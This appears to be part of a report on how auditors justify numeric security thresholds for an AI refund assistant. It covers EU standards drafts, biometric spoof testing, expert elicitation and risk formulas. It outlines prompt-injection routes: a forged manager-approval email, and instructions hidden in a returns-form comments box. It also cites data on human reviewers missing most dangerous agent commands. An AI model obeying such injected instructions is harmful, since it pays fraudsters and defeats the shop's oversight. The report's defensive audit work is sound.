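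prEN 18282 relies on the provider's general risk management to determine how much risk is acceptable. It has a clause on risk acceptance (9.3) but doesn't set up a separate risk process. The companion draft, CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for comment in the same month.

On 7 May 2026, CEN submitted prEN 18282 to its national members for comment and voting. The public comment periods in Germany and Finland closed in July. The catalogue entry gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date and lists the draft as not harmonised. Publication alone wouldn't create a presumption of conformity, because the Commission would still have to assess the text and publish the reference. The cover carries a warning that the document may change without notice and that nobody should refer to it as a European Standard.

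### Sector catalogues and lists of attacks

Some documents are more specific than the European drafts. The *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* (2025), from Germany's federal cybersecurity office (BSI), is meant to help banks and insurers across the EU implement the AI Act. It provides practical criteria, suggests methods and tools for testing systems and checking documents, and describes a process for applying them.

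A bank's auditor can cite such a catalogue to justify what to examine and how, which helps keep the bank from leaving out an awkward topic. But in its description of the catalogue, the BSI mentions criteria, methods and tools, and no pass marks. The BSI followed it in July 2026 with a draft of another catalogue, A5. An auditor who cites either document for a threshold should be able to name the criterion that contains the figure.

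For attack methods, auditors can turn to *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI*, from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI. It groups attacks by how they work and how much the tester has to know about the model. Some attacks use the model's gradients, which show how the output shifts when the input changes slightly, and others need no knowledge of the model's internals. Its chapter on test adequacy includes coverage criteria based on how strongly the units inside a neural network respond to test inputs. High coverage means that the tests exercised much of the network, which can happen even when attacks succeed.

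The ETSI document would be a good source for an auditor who has to explain why a test of an image classifier included the Carlini/Wagner attack or the Square attack. Both attacks make small changes to an input so that the classifier gets it wrong. The citation would be of little use in an audit of the refund assistant, because an email that claims a manager has approved a refund works differently.

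### Biometrics, where there are numbers to cite

Biometric login shows what a more complete set of standards looks like. In a presentation attack, someone holds a printed photo up to a camera or presses a silicone finger onto a sensor. ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the international standard for testing defences against this. Testers group the fakes into "species", each made in the same way from the same materials, and calculate an error rate for each species:

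attack presentation classification error rate = fakes of one species that the detector takes for genuine ÷ all fakes of that species presented

The worst species among attacks of similar difficulty determines the result. Suppose a tester presents ten species of fake face a hundred times each. Nine never get through, and one kind of silicone mask gets through 60 times. The overall rate is 6%, but the result that counts is the mask's 60%. ISO/IEC 30107-3 also separates the spoof detector's errors from the rate at which the whole system accepts an attacker, just as the refund audit separates what the model requests from what the payment system pays.

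This gives an auditor a metric and a method of calculating it. It gives no pass mark. Other bodies have added those:

| Source | Limit on successful spoofs | Limit on accepting the wrong person |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-63B, 2017 edition | 10% for each attack type (recommended) | 1 in 1,000 |
| FIDO Alliance requirements, 2018 | 20% | 1 in 10,000 |

NIST, the US standards institute, publishes authentication guidelines for federal agencies in SP 800-63B. The FIDO Alliance is an industry group that certifies login technology. Both used the ISO method for testing spoofs and published their limits within about a year of each other. A sensor fooled 15% of the time by one kind of fake finger would have met FIDO's limit but not NIST's recommendation. They wrote for different users, so citing either one shows only that its limit was reasonable for that body's purpose.

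A standard's edition matters as much as its publisher. NIST SP 800-63B tightened its limit on accepting the wrong person from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 in the 2025 edition, so a citation without a year could mean either limit. FIDO has also revised its requirements since 2018, so anyone certifying a product now needs the current version.

The false match rate is how often a biometric system accepts the wrong person. Testers measure it with people who present their own faces or fingers and don't try to deceive the system. It covers a stranger who picks up a phone and tries to unlock it, but NIST warns that it doesn't account for spoofing. A vendor who cites a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 as proof of security against attackers is using the wrong threat model.

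NIST is cautious about biometrics because matching is probabilistic and a face isn't a secret. Its guidelines therefore allow biometrics only together with a physical device the user has. The 2017 version also limited consecutive failed attempts to five, or ten if the system had good enough spoof detection. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, five independent attempts by strangers would have about a 0.5% chance of producing a match, and the strangers would still need the device. These controls make the 1 in 1,000 limit easier to accept, but they don't explain why NIST chose it instead of 1 in 2,000.

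A tester needs a confidence level as well as a limit to work out the size of a test. To show with 95% confidence that a false match rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000, a tester who sees no false matches needs 29,956 independent comparisons. Comparing 246 people with one another gives 30,135. FIDO's 2018 requirements used 80% confidence, at which the same limit needs 16,094 comparisons, or 180 people, more than a quarter fewer. Comparisons that share a person aren't fully independent, so careful testers allow for that.

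Biometric systems suit numeric requirements in a way that AI assistants don't yet. In every biometric product, the harmful event is that the system lets in the wrong person. Laboratories can build the same silicone finger from the same recipe, and the login screen can lock after a few failures. With assistants, the harmful event might be a wrongful refund at one company and a leaked medical record at another, and attackers can reword a malicious email in seconds.

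Using NIST's old 90% threshold for the refund assistant would therefore be a mistake, even though "90% resistance to attack" sounds general. A fraudster doesn't need to steal a physical device before emailing the assistant, and isn't locked out after the fifth email. If each hostile email has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, a fraudster who sends ten emails gets at least one unauthorised refund 65% of the time.

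### Checking a citation

An auditor can check any citation in the file in five steps, which take a few minutes if the source is at hand. A reviewer can repeat them later.

1. *Edition.* Record the year or version, and whether the text is a draft, a published standard or a harmonised one. Then check that nothing has replaced it. An audit file from spring 2026 that gives August 2026 for the high-risk duties was right when the auditor wrote it, and is wrong now.

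2. *Clause.* Cite the paragraph and read it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* links prEN 18282 to Article 15(4), whereas the draft itself gives Article 15(5). Article 15(4) is about errors, faults and feedback loops, so an auditor who copied the reference would be citing the wrong duty for an attack. It also matters how binding the wording is. In NIST's 2017 edition, the 1 in 1,000 limit was a "shall" and the 90% resistance figure only a "should". In prEN 18282, Annex D on AI-specific assets is binding on anyone who claims to follow the standard, and Annex A is only guidance.

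3. *Scope.* Check that the source covers this kind of system, this use and this part of the system. The refund assistant is probably outside the Act's high-risk duties, and its payment rules are outside prEN 18282.

4. *Threat model.* Compare the attacker in the source with the attacker in the security claim. The auditor should look at what each attacker knows, how many attempts each gets and what else stands in the way.

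5. *Value.* Find the exact words that fix the setting. If the source contains a number, note the metric, the unit and the confidence level that go with it, and any reason the source gives. If it contains only a method, cite it for the method. If it contains a word like "appropriate", the auditor still has to supply the number and the reason.

Here is how some plausible sentences from an audit of the refund assistant come out of the check.

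| Sentence in the audit file | Problem | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| "The limit is 1%, as Article 15 of the AI Act requires." | Article 15 contains no number, and the assistant is probably not high-risk. | "We fixed the limit before testing, as Article 9(8) would require for a high-risk system. Our reasons for choosing 1% follow." |
| "We tested the assistant to European standard EN 18282." | The standard is still a draft. | "We designed the tests with reference to clause 11.5 of prEN 18282, draft of May 2026." |
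| "The assistant must resist 90% of attacks, following NIST." | The figure is for biometric spoofs, comes from a superseded edition and assumes a limit on attempts. | No citation. The limit needs a reason from the shop's own risks. |
| "We took the attacks from ETSI's list." | The listed attacks mostly target classifiers. | "We used prompt injection attacks, chosen as described below." |

The better versions make weaker claims, but a reader can confirm them by looking up the sources. That is more useful to the shop than a list of famous names that don't support its claims.

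### How much weight to give a standard

Standards make audits easier to compare and harder for a client to soften. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor can usually presume that a standard is suitable if it was developed through a transparent process. Harmonised standards also provide legal certainty, which the Commission says is the benefit companies seek from them.

One objection is that standards are slow. The draft prEN 18282 reached a stage in May 2026 that was due on 27 August 2025, according to its catalogue entry, more than eight months earlier. In its February reply, the Commission said the delays concerned it and that it had urged CEN and CENELEC to act. It was considering guidance to fill the gaps, but had no plans then to write "common specifications", the rules that the Act lets it issue itself if standards fall short. In October, EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to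 improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reported Commission proposals to speed up the system and give smaller companies a bigger part in it.

The speed of writing a standard matters more in AI security than in most fields because attackers adapt. A ten-year-old standard for ladder strength can still be right, but a list of prompt injection attacks might be out of date before the committee has dealt with the comments on it. Standards are better suited to things that change slowly, such as how to count attempts, what to disclose about the attacker and when to fix the threshold.

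Standards are also negotiated. The Commission calls the process private, market-driven and based on consensus. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the AI work. The Commission replied that, in a 2025 questionnaire, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts in JTC 21. This rebuttal is weak because the Commission holds no official statistics of its own, and the committee's membership list doesn't show who employs each expert. An "independent" expert may be a consultant with clients in the industry, and the group had asked for consultants to disclose their clients. A headcount also doesn't show who writes the text. But the Commission reasonably argues that the work needs people who build these systems, and that companies will be the main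 users of the standards.

Secrecy is the objection that matters most for justifying thresholds. CEN and CENELEC's rules require working documents to stay within the participating bodies, and their code of conduct forbids participants from revealing, without consent, who said what or who the speaker works for. An outsider who sees a limit of 5% therefore can't tell whether the committee chose it because the evidence supported it or because it was halfway between what two companies wanted. An auditor can then cite the limit but not the reason for it, and so can't judge whether that reason applies to the system being audited.

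In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. In its defence, the Commission argues that the ruling applies to a standard only once its reference is published in the Official Journal, and so doesn't cover drafts, minutes or agendas. It also argues that releasing these documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted in April 2026 that the Court had taken no position on documents from the drafting process.

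The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November and found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of a standard before approving it. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make those bodies more transparent, and added a series of suggestions. Her office announced the outcome on 27 November in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Commission's main public statement on these questions is its February reply, which predates the suggestions. Her suggestions don't bind the Commission, so auditors can't count on seeing the minutes.

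The public still has some access to the drafts, and anyone can comment during the enquiry stage. Finland's standards body, SFS (2026), let registered users read prEN 18282 and propose changes. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Germany's national edition of the draft, costs from €149.80. That price is low for an audit firm but quite high for a customer who wants to know what "tested with reference to prEN 18282" means.

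The secrecy objection applies to private thresholds as well as standard ones. An auditor and a client who agree on 1% in a meeting are also negotiating in private, with fewer people involved and a stronger interest in a pass. The objection is therefore a reason to ask for evidence behind both kinds of threshold, not to prefer private ones.

It is also unclear whether general AI standards could supply the numbers. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) argues that general standards can't set performance thresholds that make sense in every sector, and proposes adding sector profiles. A profile for clinical decision support, for example, would use the general testing methods but add its own metrics, operating conditions and thresholds, in line with how health authorities already assess technology. However, *Lost in Vagueness* reports that the Commission's research centre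 wants a small number of general requirements, with sector-specific ones only where strictly necessary.

The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards makes this harder. Under it, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and allow objective verification. A general standard that lets each provider choose its own attack success rate would have difficulty meeting the clarity requirement. Setting a single rate for everyone would meet that requirement, but the rate would suit few providers.

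Sector profiles seem the more promising way to get numbers that auditors can cite, but writing them requires detailed knowledge of each sector. For automated refunds, that would include how often fraudsters try again and which orders they target. A shop's fraud manager is more likely to know this than a European standards committee.

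## Consulting domain experts

Suppose the shop's owner will accept at most 5% of persistent fraudsters getting an unauthorised refund. To turn that into a limit per email, the auditor needs to know how many emails such a fraudster sends before giving up. A shop that has only just connected an assistant to its payment system has no records of this, but the fraud manager may be able to estimate it from years of dealing with the same trick by phone.

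"The fraud manager thinks about six" is weak support for a threshold, because readers can't tell whether six was a careful estimate, a guess or the number the client wanted. Structured expert elicitation is a family of methods for collecting expert judgments in a way that others can check.

### Questions for experts and questions for the owner

Experts are useful for questions that have a true answer the auditor can't measure in time. In the refund audit, these include how many hostile emails will arrive in a year, what a successful attack costs, including staff time and bank charges, and which attacks are realistic. Later records could prove an expert's estimate on any of these wrong. If existing records already answer a question, the auditor should use them instead.

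Someone with the authority to accept risk must still decide how much to accept. The owner can accept losses that fall on the shop. If a hostile email could also divert another customer's refund to the attacker, the fraud manager can estimate how often that would happen, but expertise in fraud doesn't entitle anyone to accept the loss on customers' behalf. The owner has to answer for that decision, within the law and preferably after hearing from customers.

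If auditors ask an expert "What failure rate would be safe enough?", the answer will combine an estimate of the threat with the expert's own tolerance for risk, and nobody can separate the two afterwards. It is better to ask only for the estimate, such as how persistent fraudsters are.

### One elicitation, step by step

The best-known method is Delphi, which *Scalable Delphi* (2026) credits to Dalkey and Helmer's work in the 1960s. Experts answer in several rounds, see anonymised feedback between rounds, and interact only in controlled ways. The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a modified Delphi that adds an open discussion.

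The auditor first assigns roles. *Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model*, a case study on the spread of an oyster parasite, separates the team that writes the questions and runs the discussion from the experts who answer. If one person has several roles, the team should specify them clearly and limit the bias from having a stake in the result. For example, the assistant's developer can explain to the panel how the assistant works but shouldn't estimate how persistent fraudsters are, because a low estimate would produce a looser threshold.

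A diverse group is better than a single expert because its members can share information and, as *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* notes, cross-examine one another's reasoning. Everyone on the panel declares who employs them, who is paying them and whether they gain if the assistant launches on time. Someone with a conflict of interest can still take part if their knowledge is rare, but the auditor should then calculate the result with and without their input.

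Each question put to experts needs a single meaning. "How persistent are fraudsters?" could mean several things. It is much better to ask, "If a fraudster's first hostile email fails and nobody blocks the sender, how many will the fraudster send in total, on average?" Experts can misread even a careful question. In a pilot on AI and cybercrime, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) had to discard the answers of two experts who had misunderstood what they were estimating (*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*).

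Each expert then privately gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies between the first two. The fraud manager might answer 3, 15, 6 and 80%. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses this four-step format to reduce overconfidence. The experts also write down their reasons. Since they choose their own confidence levels, the analyst has to convert the ranges to a common level before comparing them.

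In the discussion, the experts look at one another's estimates and reasons. They might find that one of them counted only emails while another included phone calls. The aim is to clear up such ambiguities and share evidence; the experts don't have to agree. They then revise their estimates in private. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used the protocol to rank emerging issues, kept the scores anonymous in both rounds so that peer pressure wouldn't distort them.

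Estimates usually move closer together in the second round. In *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates*, where experts judged how land use affects African wildlife, the standard error fell for 85% of vertebrate scores and 88% of plant scores. The experts may have understood the question better, or they may have deferred to a persuasive colleague, so a narrower spread isn't by itself evidence of accuracy.

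Finally, the analyst uses a formula to combine the second-round estimates. The auditor should choose this formula before seeing any of the estimates. The whole process can be short, as in the cybercrime pilot, which allowed fifteen minutes per question. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* recommends remote sessions to keep costs down.

### Equal weights and Cooke's method

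The simplest formula gives every expert the same weight. Cooke's method, also called the Classical Model, gives more weight to experts who do well on "seed questions", whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't. The shop's own records could supply some of these, such as what share of refused customers wrote again last March. An auditor can use both Cooke's method and Delphi, because Delphi governs how experts exchange information, not how their answers are weighted.

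For each seed question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. The expert should think there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the low figure, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert would therefore see 5% of the true answers fall below the range, 45% in its lower part, 45% in its upper part and 5% above it. Cooke's method measures how far the actual results depart from this:

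discrepancy = 2 × q × sum of [s × ln(s ÷ p)]

Here q is the number of seed questions, s is the share of answers that fell in each of the four places, and p is the expected share. A place with no answers adds nothing. The *calibration score* is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would show a discrepancy at least this large, which the method approximates using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The *information score* is higher for narrower ranges, so experts can't do well just by giving very wide ranges, such as zero to a million. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores.

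Suppose three experts answer ten seed questions and then estimate how many emails a persistent fraudster sends. A real panel should be larger.

| Expert | Estimate | Seed answers below range / lower part / upper part / above range | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud manager | 6 emails | 1 / 4 / 5 / 0 | 0.68 | 1.2 | 56.0% |
| Payments analyst | 9 emails | 0 / 5 / 5 / 0 | 0.55 | 0.8 | 30.1% |
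| Security researcher | 30 emails | 2 / 3 / 3 / 2 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 13.8% |

Weighting the experts equally gives an average of 15 emails. If attempts are independent, keeping a fraudster's overall chance of success at or below 5% requires a success rate per email of at most 1 − 0.95^(1/15), or 0.34%. Cooke's weights lower the average to 10.2 emails, which raises the threshold to 0.50%. An assistant that wrongly pays out on 0.4% of hostile emails would fail under the first threshold but pass under the second.

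The threshold also depends on the order of the calculation. If the analyst converts each estimate into a threshold first and then averages the three with equal weights, the result is 0.53% instead of 0.34%.

With ten seed questions, a single answer can change Cooke's weights a lot, even though they look more scientific. If one of the answers that fell below the security researcher's ranges had fallen inside, the researcher's calibration score would have been 0.31 instead of 0.10, their weight would have risen to 33%, and the threshold would have dropped to 0.35%. Users of the method can also set a minimum calibration score below which an expert gets no weight, as *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019) explains. A minimum of 0.2 would exclude the researcher and raise the threshold to 0.73%.

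*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's argument that ten seed questions are too few to show whether experts are calibrated. They calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgments, far more than a shop would ask its fraud manager to make.

The evidence that weighting experts by accuracy improves the result is mixed. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes a comparison by Cooke and Goossens in which Cooke's method beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. However, they scored the results with the method's own formula, on the same seed questions that had set the weights, and a fair test needs new questions.

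*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) tested ways of weighting experts, using eight simulated experts and twenty seed questions. Plain accuracy weights reduced the error on new questions by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. The optimised version of the method put nearly all the weight on one or two experts and gained little or nothing. Simulated experts behave more consistently than real ones, however. In *Chimeric forecasting* (2022), which combined real forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths, weighting human judgment by past performance didn't reliably improve on equal weights. For deaths, it helped or hurt depending on how the analysts filled in missing forecasts.

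Equal weights are therefore the safer default for a small panel with a few seed questions. Calculating the threshold both ways is still worthwhile. If the verdict depends on the weights, as it does for the assistant with a 0.4% rate, the experts haven't settled the threshold, and the shop needs either better data or a threshold that is safe under both calculations.

### How accurate the estimates are

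Structured groups can be accurate on questions whose answers can be checked. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, whose authors helped develop the IDEA protocol, reports that groups using the protocol have accurately predicted which research findings would replicate. Sharing information has also improved the accuracy of Delphi-style forecasts.

Estimates about attackers are harder to check because victims don't report every attack and attackers' tools keep changing. In the cybercrime pilot, experts started from professional forecasters' estimate of a 25% chance that a criminal group would succeed in creating and deploying malware without AI. The experts then estimated the chance if the group had a language model that could solve particular hacking puzzles. Their estimates were 30% to 35% for the models of early 2025, and 40% to 65% for a model that could solve the hardest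 puzzles in the set. The experts disagreed widely, and nobody had a true value to compare their estimates with.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger follow-up exercise by the same research group. The group approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine estimated how AI would change a ransomware attack on a small company, in two private rounds with a discussion in between. One expert gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline without AI, and seems to have ignored the baseline.

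The experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, varied far more than their estimates of probabilities. This may be partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. Many of the shop's questions are about quantities, including how many emails a fraudster sends, so the auditor should expect wide disagreement in the answers.

The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as one might expect from people who know that their peers disagree. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. So some experts gave fairly narrow ranges even when their estimates were far from everyone else's. Such an estimate can be right, but its narrow range isn't a good reason to believe it.

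Replacing the panel with language models would be cheaper. When the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts, its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. The true values are unknown, so the comparison doesn't show which group was more accurate. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage, and present the exercise mainly as a way for experts to see where they disagree. An auditor can similarly use a shop's panel to find out which assumption matters most, then collect data on it.

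### When experts endorse the criteria

Experts also review lists of audit requirements and new metrics. Their approval can look like support for a threshold when they have approved something much more general.

Owotogbe and colleagues narrowed 2,890 publications down to 74 studies and derived 43 requirements for audits of AI robustness, meaning how well a system keeps working when its inputs or conditions change, including under attack. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate every requirement, and 81.2% of the 5,504 ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree".

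An audit should state what result counts as acceptable and adapt its thresholds to the domain. Experts should contribute while the auditor is still deciding on the acceptance criteria. The researchers recommend that standards bodies adopt common rules for backing up a claim, with a justification for each choice, rather than one universal threshold.

An auditor can cite this to support setting a threshold specific to refunds, but not to justify choosing 0.34% over 0.50%. The ratings also don't show how to balance comparability against fit. About 83% of respondents agreed that audits should use standardised metrics, and 86% agreed that they should adapt to the domain, but respondents could easily agree with both because they didn't have to say which should take priority.

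The sample is also a limitation. Of the 1,720 people the researchers invited, 143 replied (8.3%), and people who care about auditing were probably more likely to answer. Of the 128 whose answers were kept, 57% were aged 18 to 24, and 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness. The researchers warn that agreement doesn't show that the requirements improve audits or lead different auditors to the same conclusion. The number of requirements labelled "strongly supported" also depends on the threshold the researchers chose. At 75% agreement, 41 of the 43 requirements qualified, but only 28 would have at 80%.

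*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan et al., 2025) used a much smaller panel. Five researchers read three AI governance documents line by line, from NIST, the EU and the UK's data protection regulator. They recorded 136 security concerns and turned them into new indices, including an "Attack Vector Potential Index" meant to show how exposed a document leaves its users to attack. The abstract describes the work as "validated by four industry experts", though the paper's table lists one of them as an academic.

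The four experts each spent about an hour judging whether concerns from a subset, chosen mainly from the most serious, were real problems. A concern was kept if at least three experts agreed that it was real. This is reasonable support for the claim that experienced people recognise many of the concerns, but it doesn't support the indices, because checking the formulas wasn't part of the experts' task.

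The formulas needed checking, because finding more problems in a document can lower its attack index. We can reproduce all three published values of the index by sorting a document's concerns into categories by cause, squaring each category's share of the total and adding up the squares. The EU document has 19, 5 and 4 concerns in its three categories, which gives 0.51. The index therefore measures how concentrated the concerns are. If the researchers had found fifteen more concerns in the smallest category, the index would have fallen to 0.40, making the document look safer.

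Another index is described as the share of high-risk concerns that a document leaves unaddressed, but its formula divides the number of high-risk concerns by the number of all concerns. The paper gives the index for the NIST document as 69.23% in one place and 56.41% in another. An auditor who required an attack index below 0.3 because "experts validated it" would be relying on something the experts never examined. Before citing a validation, the auditor should find out what the experts saw and what they had to decide.

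### Recording an expert's number

According to the oyster study, expert judgments need the same empirical control and transparency as data. The audit file could contain the following for the persistence estimate.

| Record | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | The exact wording, the date and the system version |
| Panel | The auditor invited eight people and three accepted; their names and qualifications |
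| Interests | The shop employs the fraud manager, whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch |
| Evidence supplied | Last year's phone fraud records and a description of the assistant |
| Estimates | Each expert's ranges, best guesses, confidence and reasons in both rounds |
| Exclusions | Any discarded answers, with the reason |
| Formula | Equal weights, fixed before the first round; average the estimates, then convert to a threshold |
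| Other results | 0.50% with Cooke's weights; from 0.17% to 0.85% using one expert at a time |
| Later check | Compare with repeat attempts in the shop's inbox after six months |

The file can name the experts on the panel but label their estimates with letters instead of names, so that they can speak freely. The cybercrime pilot named its experts in the acknowledgements and published their estimates anonymously.

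The reasons are often the most useful part of the record. Suppose the security researcher wrote "30, because software can reword and resend an email at almost no cost". A reviewer can ask whether the shop blocks a sender after ten failed attempts, and whether a fraudster could get round the block with a new address. The reviewer would have no basis for these questions if the file contained only the average of 15.

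## Deriving a threshold from risk and from measured baselines

One of the owner's tolerances was that at most 5% of persistent fraudsters succeed. With the experts' average of 15 emails, that became a limit of 0.34% per email. If the owner cares more about how many bad refunds the shop pays in a year, a short calculation can turn that number into a threshold too. The other way to get a threshold from evidence is to require the system to come close to or beat a level of performance that someone has already measured or claimed.

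### Starting from tolerable harm

The first method uses this formula:

highest acceptable success rate = tolerated successes per year ÷ (hostile attempts per year × share of successes that later safeguards miss)

Suppose the shop expects 600 hostile emails a year and the owner will tolerate one unauthorised refund in that time. If the assistant can issue refunds without approval, the limit on its failure rate is 1 in 600, or 0.17%. If an employee approves each refund and stops 90% of the unauthorised ones, the limit is 1 ÷ (600 × 0.1), or 1 in 60. With the same approval and 2,400 hostile emails, the limit is 1 in 240.

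On these figures, the shop can drop the approval step only if the assistant is ten times harder to fool than it would need to be with approval. The 1 in 600 limit is also stricter than the experts' 0.34%, so an owner who wants to meet both limits should use 1 in 600.

The limit has to match the point at which the test counts a success. The refund metric counts payments in the shop's records. If the test includes the employee, the results already reflect the approval step, so the right limit is 1 in 600. The 1 in 60 limit is for a test that counts the bad refunds the assistant requests before anyone reviews them. An auditor who counted payments and compared them with 1 in 60 would count the effect of the employee's review twice, and could pass a system that loses ten times what the owner agreed to.

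"One a year" is also an average. If attacks succeed independently at exactly 1 in 600, the shop has a 63% chance of at least one loss in a year and a 26% chance of two or more. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) warns that a harm can look improbable per interaction and very likely over a year. An owner who wants to be 95% sure of no loss this year needs a limit of about 1 in 11,700 without approval, so the auditor should ask whether the owner meant that or an average of one loss a year.

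### The same calculation in car safety

Car makers already use a calculation of this kind. ISO 21448 is a standard for hazards that arise from shortcomings in a car's intended functions, even when nothing has broken. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, work through its example of an emergency braking system that sometimes brakes for no reason. Not every false alarm hurts someone. There has to be a car close behind, its driver has to be unable to avoid the collision, and the collision has to be severe enough to count. The tolerable rate of false braking is therefore

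accepted rate of harm ÷ (chance of exposure × chance that nobody can avoid the collision × chance that it is severe enough)

These three chances do the same job as the share of bad refunds that the employee misses.

*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) describes problems with this formula that also affect the refund version. One is that the formula covers only one route to the harm, while most harms have several. Suppose fraudsters also hide instructions in the comments box of the shop's returns form, 300 times a year. The one tolerated loss now has to cover both routes. If attempts by both routes succeed at the same rate and the employee stops 90% of the bad refunds, the limit on that rate falls from 1 in 60 to 1 in 90.

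The chances also depend on the system. An employee will approve more bad refunds if the assistant writes a persuasive summary of each request than if it just forwards the email. A human approval rate measured at another shop, or before this shop started using the assistant, may therefore be wrong here.

The number of attacks can also depend on how well they work. A shop that receives 600 hostile emails could receive 2,400 once attackers learn that the trick works. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) includes this effect in its example of a hypothetical AI developer. The developer first sets a limit on expected harm, such as deaths or financial damage per year. Hired attackers try to get dangerous help from the developer's AI assistant, and the developer records how long this takes them. A model of how much time real attackers would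 be willing to spend converts those times into expected harm. The developer doesn't release the assistant if the estimate is over the limit, and keeps testing after release because new attacks can raise the estimate.

### Which input matters most

The formula uses only multiplication and division, so doubling the number of hostile emails has the same effect as halving the tolerated losses. The most important input is therefore the one that could be wrong by the largest factor, which for the refund assistant is probably the estimate for the employee.

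| Hostile emails | Tolerated losses | Bad refunds the employee stops | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 90% | 1 in 60 |
| 600 | 2 | 90% | 1 in 30 |
| 2,400 | 1 | 90% | 1 in 240 |
| 600 | 1 | 95% | 1 in 30 |
| 600 | 1 | 80% | 1 in 120 |
| 600 | 1 | 13.6% | 1 in 518 |

The 90% figure has a precedent in industrial safety. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives 1 in 10 as the typical assumption for how often an operator in a well-designed plant fails to act correctly when needed. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, 1 in 100 may be achievable. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* puts an alarm with a human response in a stricter class if the combination is claimed to cut risk by more than a factor of ten.

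However, a plant operator responds to an alarm, whereas the employee who approves refunds gets no alert and sees mostly honest requests.

The 13.6% in the last row comes from a closer case. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But in a test reported by the blog Hyrax, human testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands.

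The shop shouldn't copy the 13.6%. Anthropic was explaining why it had made automatic review the default, so it had an interest in how the comparison came out, and refunds are easier to judge than code. But if the shop's employee did as badly, the limit would be 1 in 518, almost as strict as with no approval at all.

The employee's check also has to be independent of the assistant. According to a presentation by the regulator's laboratory (HSL, 2016), HSE gives no credit for a human safeguard if the operator relies on the control system's own sensor or has other demands on their time. By that standard, the check would earn no credit if the employee read only the assistant's summary or approved refunds between phone calls.

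The shop can replace the assumption with a measurement. The auditor plants some bad refund requests in the queue on normal working days, without telling the employee which ones they are, and counts how many the employee stops.

### Who may decide the tolerated loss

The owner can set the top line of the formula only for losses that fall on the shop. Failures of the most capable AI systems could harm the public, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that regulators are the most legitimate people to define how much risk from these systems is acceptable.

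Regulators in older industries have set numerical limits on risk. Koessler and colleagues describe US aviation guidance that limits failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one in a billion flight hours. For nuclear plants, Britain treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In many industries, a risk between two such limits is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable, which usually means that reducing it further would cost grossly more than the benefit is worth.

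AI has few numbers like these. The AI Act requires the remaining risk of a high-risk system to be acceptable, but Gasiola and colleagues found no specific method for calculating risk in the Commission's impact assessment or its guidelines. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a developer for promising to bring risk to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level without defining either. According to the evaluation, the developer will operate with some risk tolerance anyway, so it would be better to state it, ideally as a probability and a severity.

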